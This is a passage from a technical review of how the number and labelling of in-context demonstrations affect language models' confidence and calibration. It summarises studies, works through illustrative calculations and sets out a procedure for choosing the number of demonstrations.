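In 2026, Dhar and colleagues published results for newer, post-trained models on eight classification tasks. On average, uncorrected ECE improved only mildly as k grew, and the pattern was less regular on individual tasks. ECE got worse on When2Call and fluctuated at the largest values of k on WikiToxic, a toxic comment detection task.

They plot ECE against k without listing the values, but two averages indicate the size of the effect. Over three open models and all eight tasks, uncorrected ECE averaged 19.0% for prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 18.1% for prompts with 5 to 15. These ranges overlap, so going from 3 to 15 probably changes ECE by more than 0.9 points. Even so, ECE differed far more between models. With randomly chosen demonstrations, it averaged 25.7% for Phi-4-mini-instruct, 20.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.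 Neither range includes prompts with fewer than three demonstrations, so the averages don't show whether the first demonstration still raises ECE as it did in LLaMA.

Dhar and colleagues tested the fourth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 5, 6 and 8 demonstrations. It is the only recent commercial model in any of these studies, and it is no longer a frontier model. Users of the strongest current models will have to test for themselves how k affects calibration.

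*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) considers the case where users have few labeled examples. It tests Flan-T5-large, a post-trained model from Google, on seven classification tasks, with and without demonstrations. The results for two of the tasks, SST-2 and RTE, have to be set aside. For SST-2, the paper reports an ECE of 0.907 at 94.67% accuracy. With two labels, the chosen answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so ECE could not exceed about 0.53 at that accuracy. The RTE figures have the same problem, which is also a reason for some caution about the other five tasks.

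| Task | Score, zero-shot | Score with demonstrations | ECE, zero-shot | ECE with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLU++ (intent detection) | 29.2 | 40.1 | 0.231 | 0.129 |
| Hate speech | 37.1 | 40.1 | 0.318 | 0.271 |
| ANLI (language inference) | 52.3 | 52.2 | 0.356 | 0.351 |
| SST-5 (five-level sentiment) | 42.0 | 37.6 | 0.142 | 0.183 |
| Manifestos (political texts) | 14.5 | 13.0 | 0.432 | 0.476 |

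ECE fell on the two tasks where demonstrations raised the model's score, and rose on the two where they lowered it by more than a point. On ANLI, neither ECE nor the score changed much. As in Shen's comparison of models, ECE may have changed mainly because accuracy did. If a model is overconfident and its confidence changes little with k, the k with the best accuracy is also likely to have the lowest ECE.

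Fine-tuning on the same small datasets did not reliably lower ECE. It reduced ECE to 0.011 on NLU++ and 0.201 on Manifestos, but on SST-5 ECE was 0.403, more than twice the value with demonstrations. More training data lowered that error.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with five demonstrations than with none. In the LLaMA-30B results, calibration was worse (ECE was higher) with four demonstrations than with none on six of the eight tasks. Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results.

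Model size probably isn't the reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models smaller than 30B may have weak zero-shot performance, but the first demonstration also raised ECE on most tasks at 30B, a size well within the range Kadavath and colleagues tested. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated either. On OpenBookQA with eight demonstrations, ECE was 0.121 for the 7B model, 0.175 for 13B and 0.191 for 30B, even though accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.662. All three models also missed a CommonsenseQA question about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralyzed. The correct option was "analyse", and their confidence in the wrong options they chose was 0.50 at 7B, 0.87 at 13B and 0.97 at 30B.

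Both main results come from base models, so post-training cannot explain the conflict. Post-training does change how demonstrations affect calibration, but not always in the same way. On CB, the ECE of the base model LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.125 to 0.222 with one demonstration and was still 0.222 with eight. The ECE of its chat version improved from 0.287 to 0.223 with one demonstration and 0.170 with eight. But the ECE of Vicuna, another post-trained model of the same size, rose from 0.051 to 0.176 with one demonstration and stayed above its starting value with more.

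Zero-shot ECE accounts for more of the variation. Of the 24 LLaMA cases, the two with the highest zero-shot ECE (AG News and StrategyQA at 30B) both improved with the first demonstration, while nearly all the others got worse. This is partly because a model with an ECE of 0.036 has little room to improve, and a demonstration that changes accuracy and confidence by large amounts is unlikely to change both equally.

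A low ECE is more likely when zero-shot accuracy is near chance, because a model that is mostly guessing can be calibrated just by having low confidence. But near-chance accuracy is not enough to predict whether demonstrations will raise or lower ECE. LLaMA-30B was close to chance on both OpenBookQA and AG News, and the first demonstration raised ECE on one and lowered it on the other.

On AG News, some of the improvement may come from showing the model which words to use as labels. The model's mean zero-shot confidence was 0.214. If the probabilities of the four labels summed to 1, the most probable label would have at least 0.25, so some of the probability was on words that are not labels. One demonstration raised mean confidence to 0.821, almost the same as the accuracy of 0.830. A zero-shot prompt that lists the labels might have produced part of this improvement.

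Kadavath and colleagues attribute their good results largely to showing the model the answer options. Without visible options, they argue, a model has to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer. This is consistent with GPT-3's poor calibration on free-form questions. But visible options don't guarantee good calibration, since the CommonsenseQA prompts also listed them and ECE still rose sixfold. The content of the options also matters. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse. The models were biased against choosing it even with five demonstrations, and increasing the number to 20 did not help.

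Reasoning before the answer may explain why ECE stayed high on the question-answering tasks. With four demonstrations, LLaMA-30B had an ECE between 0.161 and 0.283 on those tasks, compared with 0.048 to 0.192 on text classification. But the first demonstration also raised ECE on SST-2 and CB, where the model did not reason before answering, so the initial rise must have another cause.

The starting point and the answer format are the best candidate explanations, but neither study isolates them. A proper test would run one model on the same questions with each number of demonstrations, both with and without showing the answer options.

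### A procedure for choosing k

The following procedure is for someone with a few hundred labeled examples. The numbers assume 300.

1. Split the examples at random. Keep 50 as a pool of demonstrations, 150 for comparing prompts and 100 for a final check.
2. Test k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. This puts most of the values at the low end, where ECE changes most. List the permitted labels in every prompt, including the zero-shot one.
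3. Shuffle the pool five times. For each shuffle and each k, use the first k examples as the demonstrations. The eight-shot set then contains the four-shot set, so luck in the choice of examples has less effect on the comparison between them.
4. Run the 150 comparison questions with all 26 prompts, which takes 3,900 model calls.
5. For each k, average the accuracy, the Brier score and the signed difference between confidence and accuracy over the five sets. Compute ECE as well, but do not use it to separate close candidates, because it is too noisy with 150 questions.
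6. Find the k with the best Brier score. If the bootstrap interval for the difference between it and a smaller k includes zero, take the smaller k, which is cheaper to run.
7. Choose one demonstration set of that size and run it on the 100 examples kept for the final check. Use those results, not the earlier ones, as the estimate of how well the prompt will do.

Suppose that a two-label task gives these averages (the figures are invented, and k = 2 is left out for brevity):

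| k | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | +0.05 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.74 | +0.14 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.79 | +0.10 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 0.80 | +0.07 | 0.163 |
| 16 | 0.81 | +0.08 | 0.161 |

The zero-shot prompt has the smallest difference between confidence and accuracy, but it is wrong 38% of the time and has the worst Brier score. Sixteen demonstrations give the best Brier score, but it is only 0.002 better than the score with eight. If the interval for that difference runs from −0.010 to +0.014, there is no good evidence that 16 is better, and eight is the sensible choice. If the interval for the difference between four and eight also includes zero, four would be enough.

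The final check is necessary because the lowest of many noisy ECE measurements is usually below the true ECE of the prompt that produced it. Suppose all 26 prompts had a true ECE of 0.10 and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 26 measurements would average about 0.06. In practice, the errors are not independent because the prompts share questions and demonstrations. This makes the effect smaller but does not eliminate it.

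About 40 labeled examples are too few to split into three groups. Instead, each example can serve once as the test question, with demonstrations drawn from the other 39. At 80% accuracy, 40 answers give a standard error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a very bad k but too large to choose between eight and 16. In that case, eight is a reasonable default for classification, based on the LLaMA comparison of eight demonstrations with one. It may not suit free-form answers, since eight was the worst value tested in the GPT-3 results.

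When confidence is far from accuracy at every k, the user can choose k for accuracy and correct the confidence afterwards. The user should also test k again before using it with a new model, because ECE varied much more between models than between values of k in the results of Dhar and colleagues.

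## Why confidence rises as demonstrations are added

A model's token-level confidence usually rises when a user adds demonstrations, and much of the rise often comes with the first one. This is partly because a demonstration shows the model which task the user means and which words count as answers. Demonstrations can also teach the model how inputs map to labels, but this takes more of them. The model can also become biased toward labels that appear in the prompt, which changes its confidence without adding knowledge.

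### Recognizing a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and labels it sees, then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, the model learns from the demonstrations how inputs map to labels. Only task learning depends on which label is paired with which input.

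Researchers altered the prompts to separate recognizing a task from learning how its inputs map to labels. Some prompts used random labels, so the demonstrations could help only by letting the model recognize the task. Others replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and left out any description of the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. The researchers tested both kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and Meta's open OPT models.

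With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters beat chance after eight demonstrations, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Adding demonstrations or using larger models hardly improved accuracy further. With number labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones kept improving. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested were as accurate with number labels as with ordinary labels.

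Kossen and colleagues showed that models can also learn a mapping they could not have seen in training. The models had to decide which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one beat chance, and LLaMA-2's accuracy and log likelihood rose with the number of demonstrations. On familiar tasks, models learned more slowly when "A" and "B" replaced the usual labels.

Pan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the link to confidence needs an argument. A common view is that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which the model averages over the tasks the prompt might represent:

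$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \sum_{t} p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)$$

Here x is the test input, D the demonstrations, t a candidate task and y a possible answer. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, with an integral in place of the sum. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) caution in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* that this view is more of a hypothesis.

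Suppose a model with no demonstrations gives a weight of 0.3 to the task "write Positive or Negative" and 0.7 to other continuations, such as a longer comment on the review. If the task is to write a label, "Positive" has a probability of 0.9. The model's confidence in "Positive" is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. One demonstration might raise the weight of the labeling task to 0.95, which would raise confidence to 0.86 without changing the model's assessment of the review.

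This rise depends on how the researcher computes confidence. If the other continuations never begin with a label, rescaling the two label probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.9 both before and after the demonstration. Task recognition can therefore raise raw token probabilities a lot while barely changing the rescaled ones.

The first demonstration shows the label words and the format, but learning the task has to take longer because each label carries little information. A label with two possible values can rule out, on average, at most half of a set of equally likely rules. If there are eight such rules (the label might depend on sentiment, topic, length and so on), even an ideal learner needs at least three demonstrations on average to identify the right one.

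Studies of model internals support the distinction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that task recognition and task learning depend on different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while learning heads attended more to the test question. Induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text, mainly helped the model recognize the set of labels and did not selectively favor the correct one.

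*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) measured how much a model's internal estimate of the task varied with the choice of demonstrations. It covered eight relations, such as a country's official language, with 50 prompts for each. The estimates varied widely after one demonstration, converged most between one and four, and converged only slightly more by ten. Confidence can therefore jump while the model's estimate of the task still depends heavily on which demonstration the user picked.

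### What the first demonstration changes

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence and entropy in LLaMA-30B as they added demonstrations. Entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where p_i is the probability of option i. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, and ln n when n options share it equally.

| Task | Measure | k = 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 labels) | Confidence | 0.214 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.865 |
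| | Entropy | 3.920 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.444 |
| CB (3 labels) | Confidence | 0.193 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.577 |
| | Entropy | 3.857 | 1.266 | 0.935 | 0.823 |
| DBpedia (14 labels) | Confidence | 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.705 | 0.671 |
| | Entropy | 4.105 | 1.438 | 0.848 | 0.718 |

On AG News, the first demonstration accounts for 93% of the rise in confidence and 94% of the fall in entropy between zero and eight demonstrations.

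The zero-shot entropies cover the whole vocabulary, since entropy over four labels cannot exceed ln 4 = 1.386. An entropy of 3.920 is equivalent to an even spread over about 50 tokens, and 0.650 to an even spread over about two. Most of the fall therefore comes from task recognition, as the model rules out words that are not labels. Accuracy more than doubled with the same demonstration. One news story can hardly teach a model to tell four topics apart, so LLaMA-30B must already have been able to sort news by topic.

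On DBpedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, confidence kept rising as demonstrations were added, up to four. This may be because a single demonstration shows only one of the 14 labels.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the length of the vector from which the model computes its token probabilities. If the direction stays the same, a longer vector produces more extreme probabilities. On AG News, the length rose from 78.8 to 92.3 with one demonstration and then stayed at about 92. On CB, it rose from 88.4 to 91.7 but had fallen to 87.9 with eight demonstrations, while entropy stayed far below its zero-shot level. Vector length alone therefore doesn't explain the higher confidence.

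Confidence also rises on wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger share of wrong answers had high confidence when they added demonstrations or used larger models.

### Distinct demonstrations and repeated ones

If demonstrations only showed the model the task and the labels, copies of one example might work nearly as well as different examples. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of prompts with LLaMA-7B on SST-2: distinct demonstrations, copies of one complete demonstration, and a repeated review with its label given only once.

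| Prompt | Accuracy, k = 2 | 4 | 8 | ECE, k = 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct demonstrations | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| One demonstration, copied | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| One review copied, label given once | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.219 |

Distinct demonstrations gave better accuracy and lower ECE than repeated ones at every k. Increasing the number of copies from two to eight still raised accuracy from 0.693 to 0.820, even though the extra copies contained nothing new. Perhaps repetition made the format clearer to the model. Copying only the review did not help, so the repeated label seems to matter.

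The test does not show how much of the advantage comes from variety. Eight copies of one review all have the same label, whereas eight different reviews usually include both labels, so the copied prompts may have done worse because their labels were unbalanced. A better comparison would copy one positive and one negative review four times each.

### Bias toward the labels in the prompt

Balance matters because of two of the preferences mentioned earlier, which Zhao and colleagues call majority-label bias (toward labels that are frequent in the prompt) and recency bias (toward labels near its end). They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, with equal numbers of positive and negative test reviews. After three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, recency bias outweighed majority-label bias, and nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative.

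The order of demonstrations affects accuracy even when the labels are balanced. With one positive and one negative review in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the positive review came last and 51.3% when the negative one did. Free-form answers show similar biases. On a fact-completion task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated an answer from the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. The model overused the fourth demonstration's answer about twice as much as the first's.

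A prompt with a single demonstration is the extreme case of imbalance, because its only label is both the majority class and the most recent, so both biases favor it. Zhao and colleagues attribute several drops in accuracy to this. The small GPT-3 fell from 44.7% to 33.0% on AG News when one demonstration was added, and from 36.0% to 25.9% on DBpedia. Correcting for label bias with the "N/A" method raised the one-shot DBpedia figure to 61.6%, so the model could do the task much better than its raw predictions suggested. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved from 22.0% to 79.3% on DBpedia with one demonstration and no correction, so the benefit of the demonstration evidently outweighed the bias.

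Label bias can damage calibration even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a zero-shot model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Half of its answers are "Positive" and half "Negative". One positive demonstration then triples the odds of "Positive" on every review:

| Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
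| Positive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Negative | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | −0.23 |

No answer changes, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.18. Mean confidence falls to 0.75, so a user who looked only at the average would see slight underconfidence and miss the overconfident half. This may partly explain why the first demonstration usually raised ECE in the LLaMA results. Zhang and colleagues drew a new demonstration for each question, so the label it favored varied. This variation evens out the effect on the mix of predicted labels but does not lower the ECE in this example.

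Newer models still have these biases, though often less strongly. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) repeated the majority-label test with four demonstrations from SST-2 and found smaller effects in larger and instruction-tuned models. In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models that take both images and text predicted a disease rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations.

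The effect can also depend on which label is overrepresented. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) examined models that grade other models' responses. Demonstrations skewed toward acceptance made these judges accept far more responses, but an equal skew toward rejection had little effect because it offset the judges' existing leniency. A sensible precaution is to include each label equally often, which takes at least two demonstrations when there are two labels, and to vary the order between demonstration sets.

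### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Newer models have room for hundreds of demonstrations. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B. They used up to 128 demonstrations for easy tasks (AG News, SST-2 and CommonsenseQA) and up to 240 for hard ones, which were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects. For each question, they drew six demonstration sets and generated ten candidate answers with each. They then pooled the probabilities of the answer options and computed the entropy of the pooled distribution, which they call total uncertainty.

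Total uncertainty usually fell as accuracy rose. The table compares results with the largest number of demonstrations to results with four. Questions whose uncertainty barely changed are in neither group.

| Model and task | Questions with lower uncertainty (%) | Questions with higher uncertainty (%) | Accuracy change from these questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, AG News | 90.8 | 8.7 | +15.4 |
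| Llama-3.1, CommonsenseQA | 81.2 | 16.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.1, seven objects | 83.3 | 15.3 | +11.6 |
| Mistral, seven objects | 96.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen1.5, CommonsenseQA | 15.0 | 72.6 | −2.0 |
| Qwen1.5, three objects | 36.0 | 60.8 | −4.4 |

On the easy tasks, most of the fall in entropy came with the first few demonstrations, while on the hard tasks it took many more demonstrations for entropy to fall. On the seven-object puzzle, Llama-3.1 was less uncertain on 48.4% of questions with 20 demonstrations than with four, and more uncertain on 48.8%.

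The Mistral result on the seven-object puzzle is the most useful one for calibration because uncertainty fell on nearly every question while accuracy did not change. For Qwen1.5, more demonstrations often made the model both less certain and less accurate. These figures need some caution because a few other rows in the paper's tables contain impossible values. For example, the two shares for Mistral on the three-object puzzle with 80 demonstrations add to 123.7%.

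Wang and colleagues also tested whether prompt length caused the fall in uncertainty. They compared distinct demonstrations with repeated copies of the same four or ten. Only the distinct demonstrations reduced what the paper calls epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the fall came from new information rather than length. This fits the repetition test on LLaMA-7B.

Their explanation of the mechanism has weaker support. They report that more demonstrations raise the largest logit (logits are the scores a model turns into probabilities) and widen the gap between the correct option and the others. Only gaps between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For Llama-3.1, the average gap on the three-object puzzle grew from 0.51 with four demonstrations to 0.77 with 240. But on CommonsenseQA it shrank from 2.86 with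 four to 2.53 with 128, even though entropy fell on most questions.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and remains however much the model learns. For example, a review that is half praise and half complaint may have no single correct label.

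Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, give the standard version for in-context learning:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[H[p(y \mid x, t)]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; t \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average entropy of the answer when the task is known. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the task, which measures how much the answer distribution differs between candidate tasks. This part should shrink as demonstrations narrow down the task.

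Wang and colleagues use a different calculation, which they take from Ling and colleagues. With L demonstration sets, and p_j for the answer probabilities under set j, it is

$$\text{"epistemic"} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} H(p_j), \qquad \text{"aleatoric"} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} H(p_j),$$

where p̄ is the average of the p_j. Wang and colleagues print the formula without the sum over j, but Ling and colleagues include it. In plain terms, "epistemic" here means the average entropy within a demonstration set, and "aleatoric" means the disagreement between sets.

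These formulas do not match the definitions. Take two demonstration sets and a question with two possible labels:

| Case | Probability of "Positive", set 1 | Set 2 | Total | Within sets | Between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous review | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Answer depends on the demonstrations | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The formula counts all the uncertainty about a truly ambiguous review as epistemic, even though no extra knowledge would reduce it. When the answer depends on which demonstrations the user happened to draw, the formula counts most of the uncertainty as aleatoric, although more demonstrations could settle the answer. These labels are nearly the reverse of the standard ones. Wang and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty to include the choice of demonstrations, which fits the between-set term, but average entropy within a set does not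 measure missing knowledge.

The names for the parts of uncertainty also vary in other papers, so readers have to compare the formulas rather than the labels. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) trained small models and varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 32. As demonstrations were added, aleatoric uncertainty fell steadily because more examples made the task less ambiguous, while epistemic uncertainty first rose and then dropped sharply.

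Wang and colleagues conclude that a fall in their epistemic term explains most of the fall in total uncertainty. Their figures for two larger, instruction-tuned models support this in only two of four cases:

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Total | Within sets | Between sets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, AG News | 2 → 256 | 0.148 → 0.065 | 0.057 → 0.026 | 0.091 → 0.039 | 87.6 → 90.5 |
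| Qwen2.5-14B, five objects | 1 → 240 | 0.345 → 0.245 | 0.229 → 0.124 | 0.116 → 0.121 | 62.4 → 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AG News | 2 → 128 | 0.220 → 0.049 | 0.151 → 0.018 | 0.069 → 0.030 | 88.9 → 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five objects | 1 → 120 | 0.353 → 0.202 | 0.121 → 0.082 | 0.232 → 0.120 | 74.8 → 84.1 |

For the 14B model on AG News and the 32B model on the puzzle, most of the fall came from less disagreement between demonstration sets, so the answer depends less on which examples a user puts in the prompt. For the 14B model on the puzzle, disagreement did not fall and was highest (0.133) with 120 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues report a similar rise for Llama-3.1 on the seven-object puzzle and suggest that long prompts add noise on complex tasks.

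Chung and colleagues object more broadly to methods that vary the inputs or the decoding, including Ling and colleagues' method. Small changes in the prompt can affect in-context learning strongly and unpredictably, so these methods may partly measure that sensitivity. Six demonstration sets are also few for estimating disagreement.

### Falling entropy and calibration

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which answers are correct. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to each answer it chooses has very low entropy, whether it is always right or always wrong. If accuracy stays the same, more certainty improves the calibration of an underconfident model and worsens that of an overconfident one. Dhar and colleagues describe modern models as usually overconfident in in-context classification.

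Log likelihood depends on the correct answers, unlike entropy, which Kossen and colleagues explicitly say is not a performance metric. In the Falcon results described earlier, log likelihood kept improving after accuracy had leveled off when the demonstrations had correct labels, and Kossen and colleagues report similar findings for LLaMA and LLaMA-2. The later demonstrations must therefore have raised the probability of correct labels by enough to outweigh any added confidence in wrong ones. This does not establish that calibration improved, because log likelihood also rises when a model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right.

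Entropy and log likelihood are more informative together. If a model's label probabilities are calibrated, its average log likelihood equals minus its average entropy. An average log likelihood below that level means that the model is more certain than its results justify. In the two-label example used earlier to compare measures, demonstrations raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 and confidence from 0.65 to 0.95:

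| | Zero-shot | Four-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.647 | 0.199 |
| Minus log likelihood | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| Difference | 0.031 | 0.441 |

Entropy fell by more than two-thirds and log likelihood improved slightly, but the difference between them grew about fourteenfold. A user with token probabilities and labeled questions can compute both and track the difference as demonstrations are added.

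Wang and colleagues measured entropy, accuracy and AUROC (here, how well low entropy identifies correct answers), but not ECE, the Brier score or log likelihood. For Llama-3.1, AUROC rose from 0.686 with one demonstration to 0.837 with 128 on AG News, and from 0.563 to 0.798 on CommonsenseQA. For Mistral on CommonsenseQA, it hardly changed, from 0.739 to 0.728. So demonstrations can make uncertainty more useful for finding mistakes, but this is separate from calibration. The figures for the hard tasks may contain errors, since all three models have the same value, 0.966, on the three-object puzzle with 120 demonstrations.

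Their entropy figures allow a rough check for overconfidence. A prediction with entropy H has a confidence of at least 1 − H/1.386, and the same limit applies to averages over questions. Qwen2.5-14B had an average total entropy of 0.245 on the five-object puzzle with 240 demonstrations, so the average confidence of its pooled predictions was at least 82%, but its accuracy was 72.8%. On AG News with 256 demonstrations, its average confidence was at least 95% and its accuracy was 90.5%. Qwen2.5-32B had an average confidence of at least 96% and an accuracy of 92.8% on AG News with 128 demonstrations, and at least 85% and 84.1% on the puzzle with 120. If the entropy and accuracy figures cover the same questions, both models were still overconfident on average with the most demonstrations tested.

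Wang and colleagues recommend a relatively large k because, they say, it improves both performance and reliability. Their results support the performance claim on most tasks, but if reliability means calibration, they did not test it.

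## When demonstrations carry wrong labels

Demonstrations often come from data with some wrong labels, for example because the annotators were hurried or another model did the labeling. The effect on confidence depends mostly on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes tend to make a model less certain, while consistent ones can make it confidently wrong. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, log likelihood and entropy, so conclusions about calibration are usually inferences.

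Researchers study three kinds of wrong labels:

- **Random labels.** The researcher draws every label by chance, without looking at the input. On a balanced two-label task, about half of them are still correct.
- **A fraction of wrong labels.** The researcher changes some of the labels, say 30%, and leaves the others correct.
- **Flipped labels.** The researcher exchanges the labels systematically, so that every positive review carries the label "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". With more than two labels, each class gets one fixed wrong label.

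A randomized label can still be correct by chance. If a researcher randomizes 60% of the labels on a balanced two-label task, only about 30% of all the labels end up wrong.

### What an ideal learner would do

Suppose a learner can always tell a positive review from a negative one, and it sees a long prompt in which 30% of the labels are flipped at random. If it has to predict the next label, which may also be flipped, it gives "Positive" a probability of 0.70 for a positive review. A base model has much the same task, since it continues text in keeping with what came before.

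Whether a confidence of 0.70 is calibrated depends on the test labels. If 30% of them are also wrong, the learner's predictions match them 70% of the time and its ECE is 0. If they are all correct, the same predictions match every time and the ECE is 0.30, all of it from underconfidence.

If all the demonstration labels are flipped, the same learner answers "Negative" to positive reviews with confidence close to 1. Its answers then always match the flipped labels, so they are always wrong by the true labels.

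| Labels flipped | Answer to a positive review | Confidence | ECE against equally noisy labels | Accuracy against true labels | ECE against true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Positive | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | Positive | 0.90 | 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 30% | Positive | 0.70 | 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 50% | a guess | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | Negative | 0.70 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 100% | Negative | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

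A study of wrong labels must specify which labels are used for scoring. Accuracy is also a poor way to detect wrong labels, because it stays at 100% until half of the labels are wrong, while confidence starts to fall with the first errors. But confidence doesn't distinguish 30% wrong labels from 70%, because it is 0.70 in both cases.

A learner that tried to predict the true label, and assumed that most annotators are competent, would instead answer "Positive" with a confidence near 1 despite the 30% error rate. A user who reads a model's token probabilities cannot tell in advance which of these goals the probabilities reflect.

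Real models only approximate the ideal learner. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, put the results of biased coin flips in the prompt and measured the probability of heads on the next flip. Three flips improved the models' estimates considerably, but even after 100 the estimates did not fully match the coin's bias. The models also gave recent flips more weight than earlier ones. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far toward 0 or 1. With 30% of the labels flipped, a large model might therefore give 0.90 where the ideal learner gives 0.70.

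The ideal learner also knows the task already, whereas a real model may have to learn it from the same faulty demonstrations. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* tested small models that had to learn this way, corrupting a growing share of the demonstrations while keeping the test question clean. Accuracy fell smoothly from the start, and aleatoric uncertainty rose in proportion to the noise.

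### Random labels and accuracy

The best-known experiment on random labels found that replacing correct labels with random ones hardly changed performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, 16 correctly labeled demonstrations, and 16 demonstrations with labels drawn uniformly at random. They ran each model with two methods and counted each pairing as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

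Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Min and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels. Even when every label was wrong, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations on multiple choice. It was more sensitive on classification, where its score dropped by nearly 10%.

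The choice of label words mattered more than the pairing of labels with inputs. The direct models scored another 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the correct set. This fits the idea of task recognition, which does not require correct labels.

None of this settles what happens to confidence, because the scores change only when a different label comes out on top.

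### Random labels, log likelihood and entropy

Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with measures that do depend on the probabilities. They tested ten models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, and replaced every demonstration label with one drawn at random from the task's training set. They increased the number of demonstrations up to the most the prompt could hold, which was between 13 and 140 depending on the model and the task. They must have scored the predictions against the correct labels, because no model can predict random labels better than by guessing.

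The table gives the change from correct labels to random ones, with the largest number of demonstrations.

| Model and task | Log likelihood | Accuracy (points) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, SST-2 | −0.51 | −34.8 | +0.56 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, AG News | −0.80 | −24.4 | +1.05 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, RTE | −0.22 | −14.0 | +0.25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, AG News | −0.53 | −13.4 | +0.91 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, RTE | −0.03 | −4.0 | +0.01 |
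| Falcon-40B, AG News | −0.90 | −49.4 | +0.92 |
| Falcon-7B, SST-2 | −0.20 | −6.8 | +0.20 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | −0.13 | −3.6 | +0.21 |

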